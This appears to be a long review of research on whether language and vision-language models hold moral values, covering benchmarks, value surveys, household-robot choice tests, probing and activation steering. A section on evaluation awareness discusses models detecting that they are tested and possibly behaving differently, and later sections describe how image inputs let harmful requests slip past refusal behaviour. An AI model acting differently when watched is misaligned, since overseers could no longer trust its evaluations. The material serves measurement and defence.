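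The models' rubrics also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' rubrics (5,748 against 2,542). About four fifths of the difference came from points about practical wisdom, framing or uncertainty, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The models and philosophers had nearly the same number of unique points about consequences, harm and benefit (878 and 917).

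Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check whether the philosophers' criteria were as general as the benchmark's instructions required. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to 44 per cent of them, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent, which shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording. The rise is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. The small Gemma 3 4B reached 89.0 per cent, almost level with GPT-5.4 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

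The pessimistic reading of MoReBench therefore doesn't hold up, at least as a claim that models can't identify what matters, and the optimistic reading holds for knowledge of moral considerations in tidy written cases. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether these considerations produce the models' judgements. The gap between the two columns also matters in practice, because a moderation service asks only for a verdict on the kerb photograph, and a consideration that the model names only on request may not protect the child.

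### Using the right evidence in a picture

Park and colleagues' MM-SCALE benchmark tests whether models rely on the same evidence as people when making moral judgements. Each of its 8,444 generated images comes with several written actions. Three people rated how acceptable each action was in the pictured setting, from 1 to 5, and said whether the text, the image or both had decided their rating. They named the image for 47 per cent of the actions and both for 35 per cent.

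The researchers tested three small open models and three commercial ones, the newest of which, Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026. The first task was to predict the average human rating. All six models scored about 0.94 on NDCG@5, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect. This measure can give high scores to poor rankings when the lists are short. In its simplest form, it gives 0.94 to a model that puts two actions rated 4 and 3 in the wrong order.

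The models do worse on other measures. Their ratings were off by 1.2 to 1.6 points on average, depending on the model and the prompt. Judging from the spread of ratings in the whole benchmark, a program that always answered 4 would be off by only about one point.

The second task was to put actions that share an image in the right order. It used only pairs whose average human ratings were at least one point apart, and a tie counted as half right. Models ordered between 53 and 62 per cent of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50. A human rater scored 71.8 per cent when compared with the other two. The task is difficult for people too, but disagreement among them doesn't explain the models' lower scores. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and it made several of them use fewer of the five ratings, which produced more ties.

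For the third task, GPT-4o classified each model's written reasoning by whether the rating depended on the text, the image or both. Mentioning the image did not by itself count as relying on it. For example, reasoning that described the kerb and the van but condemned the adult only because of the words "grabs a child" counted as relying on text. The table gives the results with step-by-step reasoning, as percentages.

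| Model | Pairs in the right order | Reasoning did not rely on the image, though people did | Rating changed when the image was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.2 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.4 | 64.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.5 | 54.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 65.8 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.1 | 78.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 59.0 | 42.7 |

The middle column shows that every model usually failed to rely on the image in cases where people said it mattered. The ranking of the models is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest failure rate here but had the lowest, 55 per cent, in a separate comparison of five models on 500 scenarios. GPT-4o's labels also matched those of human checkers only 71.5 per cent of the time, though most disagreements were about whether the reasoning relied on the image alone or on both sources.

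These figures don't show how often a correct verdict is based on the wrong evidence, because they also include cases where the rating was wrong. If GPT-5.2 had rated half of the cases in the middle column correctly, anywhere from 32 to 100 per cent of those correct ratings could have come from reasoning that didn't rely on the image. The researchers would have to publish the failure rate for correct ratings alone to show the true share.

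### When stated reasons are not the real ones

All these tests of reasoning are limited because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. A model might condemn the adult because the child is crying, but cite bodily autonomy as its reason. One reason to worry about this is that the models that diagnosed brain scans kept citing much the same slices while changing their diagnoses.

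The last column of the table reports a test that addresses this problem. Whenever GPT-4o judged that a model's reasoning relied on the image, the researchers replaced the image with a grey square and asked the model for a new rating. The rating changed by at least one point in only 31 to 44 per cent of cases. So the models usually gave the same or nearly the same rating without the image that their reasoning appeared to rely on.

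This doesn't prove that the image played no part. A model that rates an action 4 because the scene looks friendly may also answer 4 when it has no information to base a rating on. When Park and colleagues removed text on which the reasoning relied, ratings changed more often, in 49 to 63 per cent of cases for these six models. But removing the text also removes the action that the model is supposed to rate, so the comparison is uneven. Erasing only the van would be a fairer test. Another approach, which has its own difficulties, is to look inside the model for the reason that produced the rating.

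But people also judge first and explain later. Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop moral foundations theory, argued in 2001 that most moral verdicts come from quick intuition and that reasoning usually follows to defend them. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a blog essay, gives the example of people who would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but recoil from pushing somebody into its path, and many of them struggle to explain the difference. If moral competence required reasoning before the verdict, most people would often lack that competence.

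But competence as Haas and colleagues define it doesn't require this. A passer-by who pulls a child out of the path of a van before having time to think has still responded to the van. The van is the reason for the act because the passer-by would not have done it on an empty street. The same standard can apply to people and models, and people don't always meet it. The seminary students, for example, were less likely to help when they were in a hurry, which is a trivial detail.

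The objection is more serious for tests that grade explanations, including MM-SCALE. Its reference labels are people's own reports of what decided their ratings, and those reports could be mistaken too. Park and colleagues compared the new ratings with older labels for the same actions, which other people had given without seeing an image. The ratings had shifted about as often when people said they had judged from the text alone as when they said they had judged from the image. If the reports were accurate, ratings based on the text alone should have shifted less often. The older labels came from a different project, so this is only a warning sign. The researchers could check the reports directly by having one group rate the actions with the images and a similar group rate them without.

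## Whether measured values predict choices

A further way to check whether a model has a value is to predict its choices, since neither a good record nor a convincing explanation settles the question. Someone who has measured how much a model values children's safety should be able to predict how it will judge new cases, including photographs.

Psychologists check measures of human traits in a similar way. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, a tester might ask a model to rate the importance of privacy from 1 to 10, ask it to rank privacy against nine other values, and count how often its advice protects somebody's privacy. If privacy comes near the top on all three, the measures converge. If it comes first in the ratings and last in the advice, at least one measure is capturing something else, perhaps how appealing the word "privacy"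 sounds. Moore and colleagues assume that consistency is a necessary condition for having a value.

A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts behaviour, but it adds something only if it forecasts better than simple rules, such as always guessing the model's most common choice. Suppose the tester uses the privacy scores to forecast a model's choice in each of 100 new conflicts between privacy and speed, and gets 80 right. If the model chose privacy in 85 of the 100 conflicts, the tester would have done better by forecasting "privacy" every time.

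Measures of a model's values can also agree with each other without predicting what the model will choose. Three questionnaires might all give high scores to the answer that sounds most caring. A model that had learned to give such answers would score highly on all three, regardless of how it acted when connected to a camera.

### Virtue rankings and choices between virtues

*Virtue Semantics*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, covers both kinds of validity for Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4. The researchers used several methods to score how important each virtue was to a model relative to other virtues. If a model's scores agreed well enough across methods, they combined them and tested whether the combined scores predicted which action the model would select when virtues conflicted. Every model's scores showed some disagreement between methods, and even the most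 consistent model's scores did not correspond neatly to its choices in simple moral dilemmas.

Disagreement between the measures can't fully explain that failure, because the failure also occurred in the model whose measures agreed best. A single number per virtue may be too crude to predict choices. Suppose a model gives honesty a weight of 3 and kindness a weight of 2, and multiplies each weight by how much is at stake. If a lie would be trivial (1) but the truth would hurt badly (2), honesty scores 3 and kindness scores 4, so the model chooses kindness. A tester who knew only the weights would wrongly predict honesty, even if the model's values were perfectly stable.

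A model may also give conflicting answers about a single case. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translated models' responses to moral scenarios into formal logic to check for contradictions. In one scenario, a manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken company rules. In one response, the model treated looking for alternatives first as a universal duty, which contradicted what another response implied. The manager could not predict the model's next recommendation from either response alone.

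Random variation between runs may also cause poor forecasts. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) measured this variation with VirtueMap, a questionnaire in which a model ranks five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a colleague's spreadsheet error. The researchers scored each ranking by how closely it followed an ordering of the same responses from most to least courageous, just, truthful, temperate or wise. They kept an ordering only if more than 100 people had evaluated it and at least 95 per cent had confirmed it.

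Nine model families completed 44 runs in all, with the responses in random order. Consistency equals the share of response pairs that two runs put in the same order, so 50 per cent would mean no systematic agreement. The average was 90.3 per cent. Five responses make ten pairs, so two runs of the same model typically disagreed about one.

The models' profiles are fairly steady but also close together. On courage, the virtue with the widest range, the highest and lowest averages are 11 points apart, and the margins of error reach almost 5 points either way. The profiles can therefore distinguish the highest-scoring models from the lowest-scoring ones, but not most of the models in between. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos describe the profiles as response patterns under one procedure, not fixed properties of the models, and do not use them to predict other choices.

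Repeated runs are still useful, because noise limits how well any forecast can do. In classical test theory, the highest correlation a tester can expect to observe between a measure *x* and a behaviour *y* is

*r*ₘₐₓ = √(*r*ₓ · *r*ᵧ)

where *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the two, meaning how closely each agrees with itself when repeated. If a value score has a reliability of 0.81 and a model's choices have one of 0.49, the correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.63, even if the value fully determines the choices apart from noise. A tester who finds a weak link should therefore repeat both the measurement and the choices before concluding that the value has no influence.

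### A survey of 106 models

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger study to test whether models have values, which they define as a stable preference structure. They placed each of 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 situations, which combined four features (economic conditions, social norms, risk in the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. They tested 23 closed models and 83 open ones, with about 150,000 prompts per model. They then converted the answers into scores on ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and security.

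They report that models "swing" between answers when a question is repeated, but also show "rigidity", a pull towards certain positions that is hard to correct. Their first evidence comes from asking GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in a tweet, five times for each tweet. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent predictions, and both models repeated their most common answer much more often than that answer was correct. This shows that a model can be consistently wrong about emojis, but it isn't evidence of moral commitments.

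The survey answers are more relevant. Zhang and colleagues compared the spread of each model's scores with the spread within national populations. They found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied human group, and concluded that models have a concentrated core of values. But the human figures measure differences between many people, while each model's figure measures how one system's answers vary across situations. A fairer comparison would ask one person the same questions in all 625 situations, and that person might also vary less than a country does.

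Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest commercial models in the paper's main table, also fit the idea of a tight core least well. Their spreads are 0.453 and 0.480, compared with 0.150 for GPT-5 and 0.080 for GPT-4.1. A wide spread isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the situations may give good reasons to answer differently.

Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the situation, while those for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed. If this also holds for photographs, a model's concern for a child's welfare should be among its steadier tendencies. Step-by-step reasoning made the models 10 to 14 per cent less responsive to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, but 13 per cent more responsive to risk.

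The scores may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. How important people consider one value is related in a regular pattern to how important they consider others. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* reports that models given standard prompts did not reproduce this pattern. A tester may therefore learn less about a model's other priorities from a high "security" score than they would about a person's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scales were designed for people and may miss features of a model's values that people don't share.

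They also tested predictions about how to change a model's values, though not about what the model would choose. For two small models, they predicted the least resource-intensive method that would shift each of the ten values: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or full retraining. On a separate dataset, the predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so predicting "a prompt" every time would have been right more often.

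### Choices about household scenes

The survey and the virtue rankings use only text, while *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests what models choose when they see a scene. The benchmark has 8,707 generated pictures of homes, drawn as if through a robot's camera, and 59,612 possible actions. In one picture, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall and crying. The robot can clean the floor, which favours safety, or try to comfort her, which favours her feelings.

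Each picture comes with a short text describing the robot's task and the situation. To label the actions, the researchers had language models write how each affected person would react to an action, infer from those reactions which value the action served, and sort the values into ten household norms. They tested ten open VLMs that are common in robotics, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and left out general-purpose commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

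In the first task, the model picked the action it considered most appropriate. It did this five times per picture, with the actions in a different order each time. The researchers turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each norm *i* a strength *w*ᵢ such that

P(*i* chosen over *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) consistently ranked high, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information ranked lower for most models. This ranking is close to the interpretation of a value as a single preference order, and it is based on choices rather than self-descriptions.

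In the second task, the researchers told the model which norm to put first. The table shows the percentage of the time it then chose an action that served that norm. The average and the row for a model that ignores the instruction are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Requested norm matches the usual choice | Requested norm conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7 | 24.6 |
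| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8 | 18.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8 | 13.4 |
| Average of all ten models | 73.9 | 19.3 |
| Choosing at random | about 35 | about 20 |
| Ignoring the request and always making the usual choice | 100 | 0 |

When the request conflicted with their usual choice, the models scored 19 per cent on average, no better than chance. The request still seems to have had some influence, though far too little for an owner to rely on. A model that ignored every request, made its usual choice 60 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random would score about 74 per cent when the request matched its usual choice, like the average model, but only about 8 per cent when it conflicted. This estimate is rough, since a model that departs from its usual choice probably favours some alternatives over others.

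Part of the failure came from using broad labels. When the researchers asked for a specific value, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", instead of a broad norm, average accuracy in the conflicting cases rose from 19 to 25 per cent. With about seven actions per picture, choosing at random would score roughly 15 per cent if only one action served the specific value. But misunderstanding can't be the only cause, because even when a model could correctly say which norm an action served, it followed a conflicting request in only 16 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

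Lack of ability doesn't explain the failure either. After fine-tuning on other scenes from the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-2B followed conflicting requests 77.8 per cent of the time, so a model of that size can match actions to requested norms, at least on pictures similar to those it was trained on.

The pictures may matter less than the benchmark's design suggests, because the actions and context are given in words. A model might choose "wipe up the water" without using the picture of the hallway. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the first task with only text, with the picture but no written context, and with the actions alone. They published the strongest and weakest norms for each version, but not how often the choice changed in individual scenes.

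### A stable value or an insensitive habit

A strong preference for safety could be a stable value or a habit that depends little on the situation. Either would produce a high safety score and be hard to change with instructions.

Good values sometimes require a model to resist an instruction. If an owner tells a household robot to put efficiency first, and the fastest route would leave a toddler next to an open oven, the robot should not comply. A model that always followed the requested norm would have only the priorities of whoever wrote the last prompt. But if the owner asks the robot to look away while someone is dressing, it has good reason to obey, and a slightly damp floor is not enough to justify refusing.

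If a model values safety, its choices should depend on how much is at stake. It should give safety more weight when a puddle lies at the feet of an elderly man than when a few drops have fallen in an empty corner. As the loss of privacy grows, it should at some point choose privacy over safety. A model that acts safely out of habit would choose the safe action in all of these scenes.

RobotValues can't distinguish the two because it doesn't vary the stakes while keeping the scene the same. The prompt for writing scenarios specified "low-to-moderate" dangers and excluded scenes with one obviously correct response, so the models' preference for safety appeared in cases where reasonable people could disagree. The models may give safety too much weight, or they may be showing sensible caution for a machine that moves around people.

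A tester could draw the same room nine times, combining three sizes of puddle with three degrees of intrusion on privacy. If the model has a value, it should require a larger puddle to justify a greater intrusion, whereas a habit should produce nearly the same choice in all nine pictures. The tester would then forecast the model's choices in other rooms from the puddle size at which its choice changes for each degree of intrusion. Accurate forecasts would be evidence of predictive validity for pictures, as long as they were more accurate than the rule "always choose safety".

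### Values in real conversations

Tests of this kind use situations that researchers have designed. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues instead studied real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also produced 91 per cent of the sampled conversations, then listed the values in each response. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response, whether Claude stated it or only acted on it.

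The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the labels are accurate, but it doesn't show that the values caused the responses.

Huang and colleagues describe a few of the values as stable across contexts. They measured stability by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), so a lower figure means a steadier value. Transparency was the steadiest across tasks at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30. Both figures are above 1, so even these two values appeared much more often in some tasks than in others. Most other values depended heavily on the topic. For example, "healthy boundaries" was typical of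 relationship advice.

How often a model expresses a value is also a poor guide to how much that value matters to it. A conversation about a spreadsheet gives Claude no occasion to protect a child, so a low count for child safety may only reflect what people asked about. Some of the values may also come from the user. When Claude supported a user's values, its response repeated one of them 20.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted. The cases of strong resistance, about 3 per cent of conversations, are the most informative because Claude was acting against what the user wanted.

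The main results do not separate conversations with pictures from those without, so they can't show whether Claude expresses the same values when a user uploads a photograph. Researchers could adapt the method to test this by taking one kind of request, such as advice about a quarrel between neighbours, and comparing the values in responses to typed accounts with those in responses to photographs. People who upload photographs may have different quarrels, so the comparison would show how values differ in use but wouldn't isolate the effect of the picture. The method also needs a model that people are already using, so it can check forecasts only after release.

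### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test can predict how a model behaves in use only if the model behaves similarly when tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual because its training rewarded good behaviour in tests, or worse because nobody can be hurt in a simulation.

In the most recent measurement of this ability, *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from and used the answers to score how much it looked like a test. They report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and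 in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks it to. They don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested without being asked, or whether it then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test and changing behaviour can diverge substantially. A tester therefore can't infer from an AUROC of 0.89 how many moral verdicts would change in real use.

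EvalDetectBench uses transcripts of chats and coding sessions, so its scores concern cues in text. Pictures may also contain cues that a model is being tested. Many moral benchmarks use game-style drawings with a dilemma printed on them, or generated scenes with a speech bubble, which few users would upload. A doorbell camera, by contrast, produces crooked, blurred pictures with a time stamp. A model could learn to associate the benchmark images with tests and the camera pictures with real people.

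To check whether awareness of being tested affects a model's verdicts, a tester could show it pairs of pictures of the kerb scene, one a tidy generated picture and the other a blurred camera frame, with the van and the grip equally visible in both. In separate conversations, the model would judge the adult and say whether the picture came from a test. If its verdicts changed most on the pairs where its guesses about the source also changed, that awareness would be a plausible cause. Picture quality could still affect the verdicts in other ways, so the tester should include blurred pictures that are obviously from a test, such as a smudged drawing with an exam question printed below it.

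Testers need to be as careful about the source of the pictures as about the source of the text. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the responses accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores for real transcripts, and that every judge rated transcripts from Claude models as the most like real use. An image generator with a recognisable style could have a similar effect. A tester who took all the pictures from one generator might conclude that a model can detect tests, when it can only recognise that generator's work.

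## Evidence from inside the model and from further training

Tests of a model's answers can't always show what the answers depend on. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, or train it further and see which behaviors persist. Both methods are relevant to the common complaint that a model's morality is only "surface-level", which critics use to mean at least three different things.

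| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on particular words | The verdict changes when a synonym, another language or a picture conveys the same facts | The verdict stays the same in all these forms |
| The behaviour lies in the first words of the answer | After a bad start, the model continues in the same way | The model corrects itself partway through |
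| A little further training undoes the behaviour | A small set of unrelated examples changes the verdicts | The verdicts survive long training on other tasks |

A model's moral values can be surface-level in one of these ways but not in another. For example, its moral judgments might be the same in every language but disappear after a few hours of retraining.

### Particular words and first words

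The clearest evidence that behaviour depends on words comes from refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to count than moral verdicts. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3 per cent of the time when the text expressed the hazard, but only 53.3 per cent when the hazard was in the picture. The paper also examines 200 of the model's failures. In 37 per cent of them, the model seemed to overlook the risk in the picture. In the other 63 per cent, it responded to the risky element but raised no concern about it.

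This comparison may overstate how much the words themselves matter, because explicit wording also reveals what the user wants. A user who asks a bland question about a photographed object may have an innocent purpose. A fairer test would make the purpose equally clear in both versions.

Other learned tendencies depend less on wording. *Personality Vector* (2025) trained a model on English dialogues that expressed a personality trait, then merged the resulting weight changes into Korean and Chinese models. Those models' personalities shifted in the intended direction, so the trait was not tied to English vocabulary.

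The claim about first words comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which found that standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The training method seems to cause this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in an answer. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with training in stages and 3.3 with the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a text model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

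The closest evidence on moral verdicts about pictures comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that verdicts flipped at a high rate when an answer began with the opposite verdict. However, their single-letter answer format left the model no room to correct itself. A tester could instead begin an answer by condemning the adult at the kerb, let the model write another paragraph, and see whether it mentions the van and withdraws the condemnation.

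### How probes and steering work

Researchers call the vectors at each layer of a model its activations. A probe, like the one used on Othello-GPT, is a simple classifier of these activations. For wrongness, it would typically compute

P(wrong) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to cases with known labels, then check the probe on new cases. The model itself stays the same.

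Steering changes the activations while the model is working. Researchers run the model on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect and subtract one average activation from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations for a new input:

*d* = mean(*h* for wrong acts) − mean(*h* for acceptable acts)

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a simple case in VLMs, where one set of pictures shows objects in an altered colour, such as a blue banana, and the other shows the ordinary versions. Researchers can also steer with a probe's weights. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) did this on road scenes, and the models' descriptions changed to fit the altered concept.

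Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best directions for probing and steering differed in three models. Steering along the directions that best separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of about 0.96, had only weak effects on the output. In one model, Gemma, steering along a direction with an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than guessing, still changed the model's behaviour.

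A probe may also learn the wrong cue. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its probes partly relied on surface features of the text. In the kerb case, a probe trained on captions might learn only that the word "gripping" usually appears in captions of wrong acts.

Steering experiments also need controls, because a large push in any direction can disturb the output. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered a Qwen text model along a direction related to rule-based and consequence-based reasoning. This shifted the log odds between two answers by 1.715 on average, but two random directions shifted them by 0.778 and 0.640, about two fifths as much. A direction can also be less specific than its label. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that vectors made for rival ethical theories could replace one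 another.

### A direction found in text and tested on pictures

The most informative internal test for a VLM would be to find a direction for wrongness using only text, then check whether it responds to pictures and controls verdicts on them. For the kerb case, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the adult's act is wrong, and compute the direction from the model's activations.
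2. Show the model photographs, and check whether wrong acts score higher along this direction than acceptable acts that look similar.
3. Add the direction while the model judges a photograph of a rescue, and subtract it while the model judges one of abuse. The verdicts should change, but the model's count of the vehicles should not.
4. Repeat the third step with random directions of the same length, and with the question reversed so that "yes" means "acceptable".

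Reversing the question distinguishes a direction for wrongness from one that merely makes the model answer "no". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) used this idea on text models, wording the task so that a model that recognised harm would give an accepting answer instead of a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction seemed to leave their perception of harm unchanged.

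Literature searches up to October 2026 found no study that ran this test for moral wrongness in a VLM. The nearest substitute is a study of refusal, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction from typed requests alone, then asked five VLMs to caption safe and unsafe images. As each model processed an image, they measured how far its activation already pointed along the refusal direction and pushed it further that way.

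At first this made models refuse harmless images too. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4 per cent of them, because the activations for images pointed towards refusal whatever the images showed. The researchers removed most of this effect by subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images with no content. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Unsafe images, no steering | Unsafe images, steered | Safe images, steered |
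|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 |

A direction learned from words could therefore separate harmful from harmless pictures and control how the models responded to them. Using it this way had almost no effect on the general ability of four of the models, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test with questions about images, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent. That is a loss of about a quarter, though D'Incà and colleagues call it modest.

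Refusal is also a poor stand-in for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the internal activity of OLMo-3, a text model, between matched requests. About three quarters of what drove its refusals lay outside the part that represented moral content. Refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, whereas moral judgement drew on much more. The test covered one model and 42 matched pairs, and a less rigorous comparison suggested that Llama's refusals use broader moral content. But if VLMs resemble OLMo-3, they might decline to caption a violent picture without distinguishing an attack from self-defence.

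Models may not represent wrongness as a single direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a separate probe on text models for each of six moral foundations. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The foundations therefore overlap but don't reduce to one scale, and a tester would need several directions to cover cases as different as cruelty and cheating.

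### Emotions and other transferred concepts

A study of emotions comes closer to the design a moral test would need. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and from images, using Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They then added the vectors while each model processed new photographs of faces.

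In Qwen3-VL, adding an image-derived vector raised the log probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered those of the other emotions by 1.43 on average. Vectors from stories had similar effects in all three models, and random directions had almost none. Steering changed Qwen3-VL's reading of emotion on 47 per cent of the faces in one set, but its reading of gender on only 2 per cent.

Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, which is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the vectors were far from identical. So a low cosine between the text and image directions for wrongness wouldn't show that the model judges the two media separately. To find out, a tester would have to steer the model with each direction and compare the effects.

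Adding the vectors for anger and fear also pushed the model towards calling a face dangerous, which is the study's closest result to the kerb scene. But this changes how the model interprets a face. If a fear vector made a model condemn the adult, it might do so by making the child seem more frightened, without changing how much weight the model gave to a child's fear.

Other attempts to transfer vectors between text and images had mixed results. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that text-based vectors failed to steer how a VLM described images, although image-based vectors worked. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports successful transfer both ways, but the transferred vectors needed greater strength. The results may differ because of the models, the concepts or the way researchers built the vectors. The personality vectors learned from dialogue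 also affected a VLM, which described its feelings about a scene differently depending on the trait. Here a standing tendency learned from text affected what the model said about pictures, though the evidence is mostly example responses.

Developers can also train a model to represent morality in a way that texts and images share. *MoralCLIP* (2025) extends CLIP, the model that Zhu and colleagues used to compare photographs with captions, by training it to place texts and images according to their moral foundations. This shows how such a representation can be taught, but it is not evidence that ordinary VLMs acquire one.

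### What adding vision does to behaviour learned from text

Adding vision can weaken safety behaviour even when the user sends only text. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the VLM LLaVA-v1.5-7B with Vicuna, the language model it is based on. Vicuna answered 9.5 per cent of a set of unsafe typed requests, while LLaVA answered 26.5 per cent. Removing harmful examples from the image training data didn't prevent the loss. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found a similar weakening in all three VLMs it examined.

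LLaVA also answered more of the safe requests in the same test, 91.2 per cent compared with Vicuna's 74.0. The gap between the answer rates for safe and harmful requests was almost the same in both models, 64.5 points for Vicuna and 64.7 for LLaVA. Image training therefore mainly made the model more likely to answer any request, and did not necessarily make it worse at recognising harm. A version trained with a method that adjusts fewer parameters did distinguish less well between safe and harmful requests, with a gap of 57 points. These models are old, and their developers gave little attention to safety in the image training, so the figures are a weak guide to current systems.

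*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) proposes that image inputs themselves also shift a model's activations away from the region where it learned to refuse. Most inputs with an image, harmful or not, fell on the "safe" side of a boundary that the researchers had derived from text. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave a related explanation, that image and text activations match poorly in the layers where safety behaviour switches on.

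Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, tested this kind of explanation by intervening on models' activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between typed requests and equivalent requests in other media, which they called the drift. They removed the part of the drift that lay along the refusal direction, then subtracted the rest from the activations. Refusals of harmful requests increased, even though this subtraction could not push a model directly towards refusal at that layer.

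The researchers also developed an adaptive version that corrects some inputs more than others. It reduced the share of harmful image requests that succeeded from 82.1 to 17.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 86.4 to 30.6 per cent for MiniCPM-o-4.5, and from 83.8 to 48.5 per cent for Qwen3-Omni-30B. A fixed correction harmed general ability when applied too strongly, presumably because it also removed useful information about the picture.

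This is good evidence that drift had masked a tendency to refuse, because Guo and colleagues predicted that refusals would return without drift. The recovery was incomplete, particularly in the largest model, so drift explains only part of the failure.

Researchers don't agree on which way pictures shift the activations. The 2025 paper describes a shift towards the "safe" side, but D'Incà and colleagues found that image activations in Gemma 3 pointed towards refusal. Both results may hold, because the 2025 paper compared each image input with its text-only counterpart, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the direction of the raw activation.

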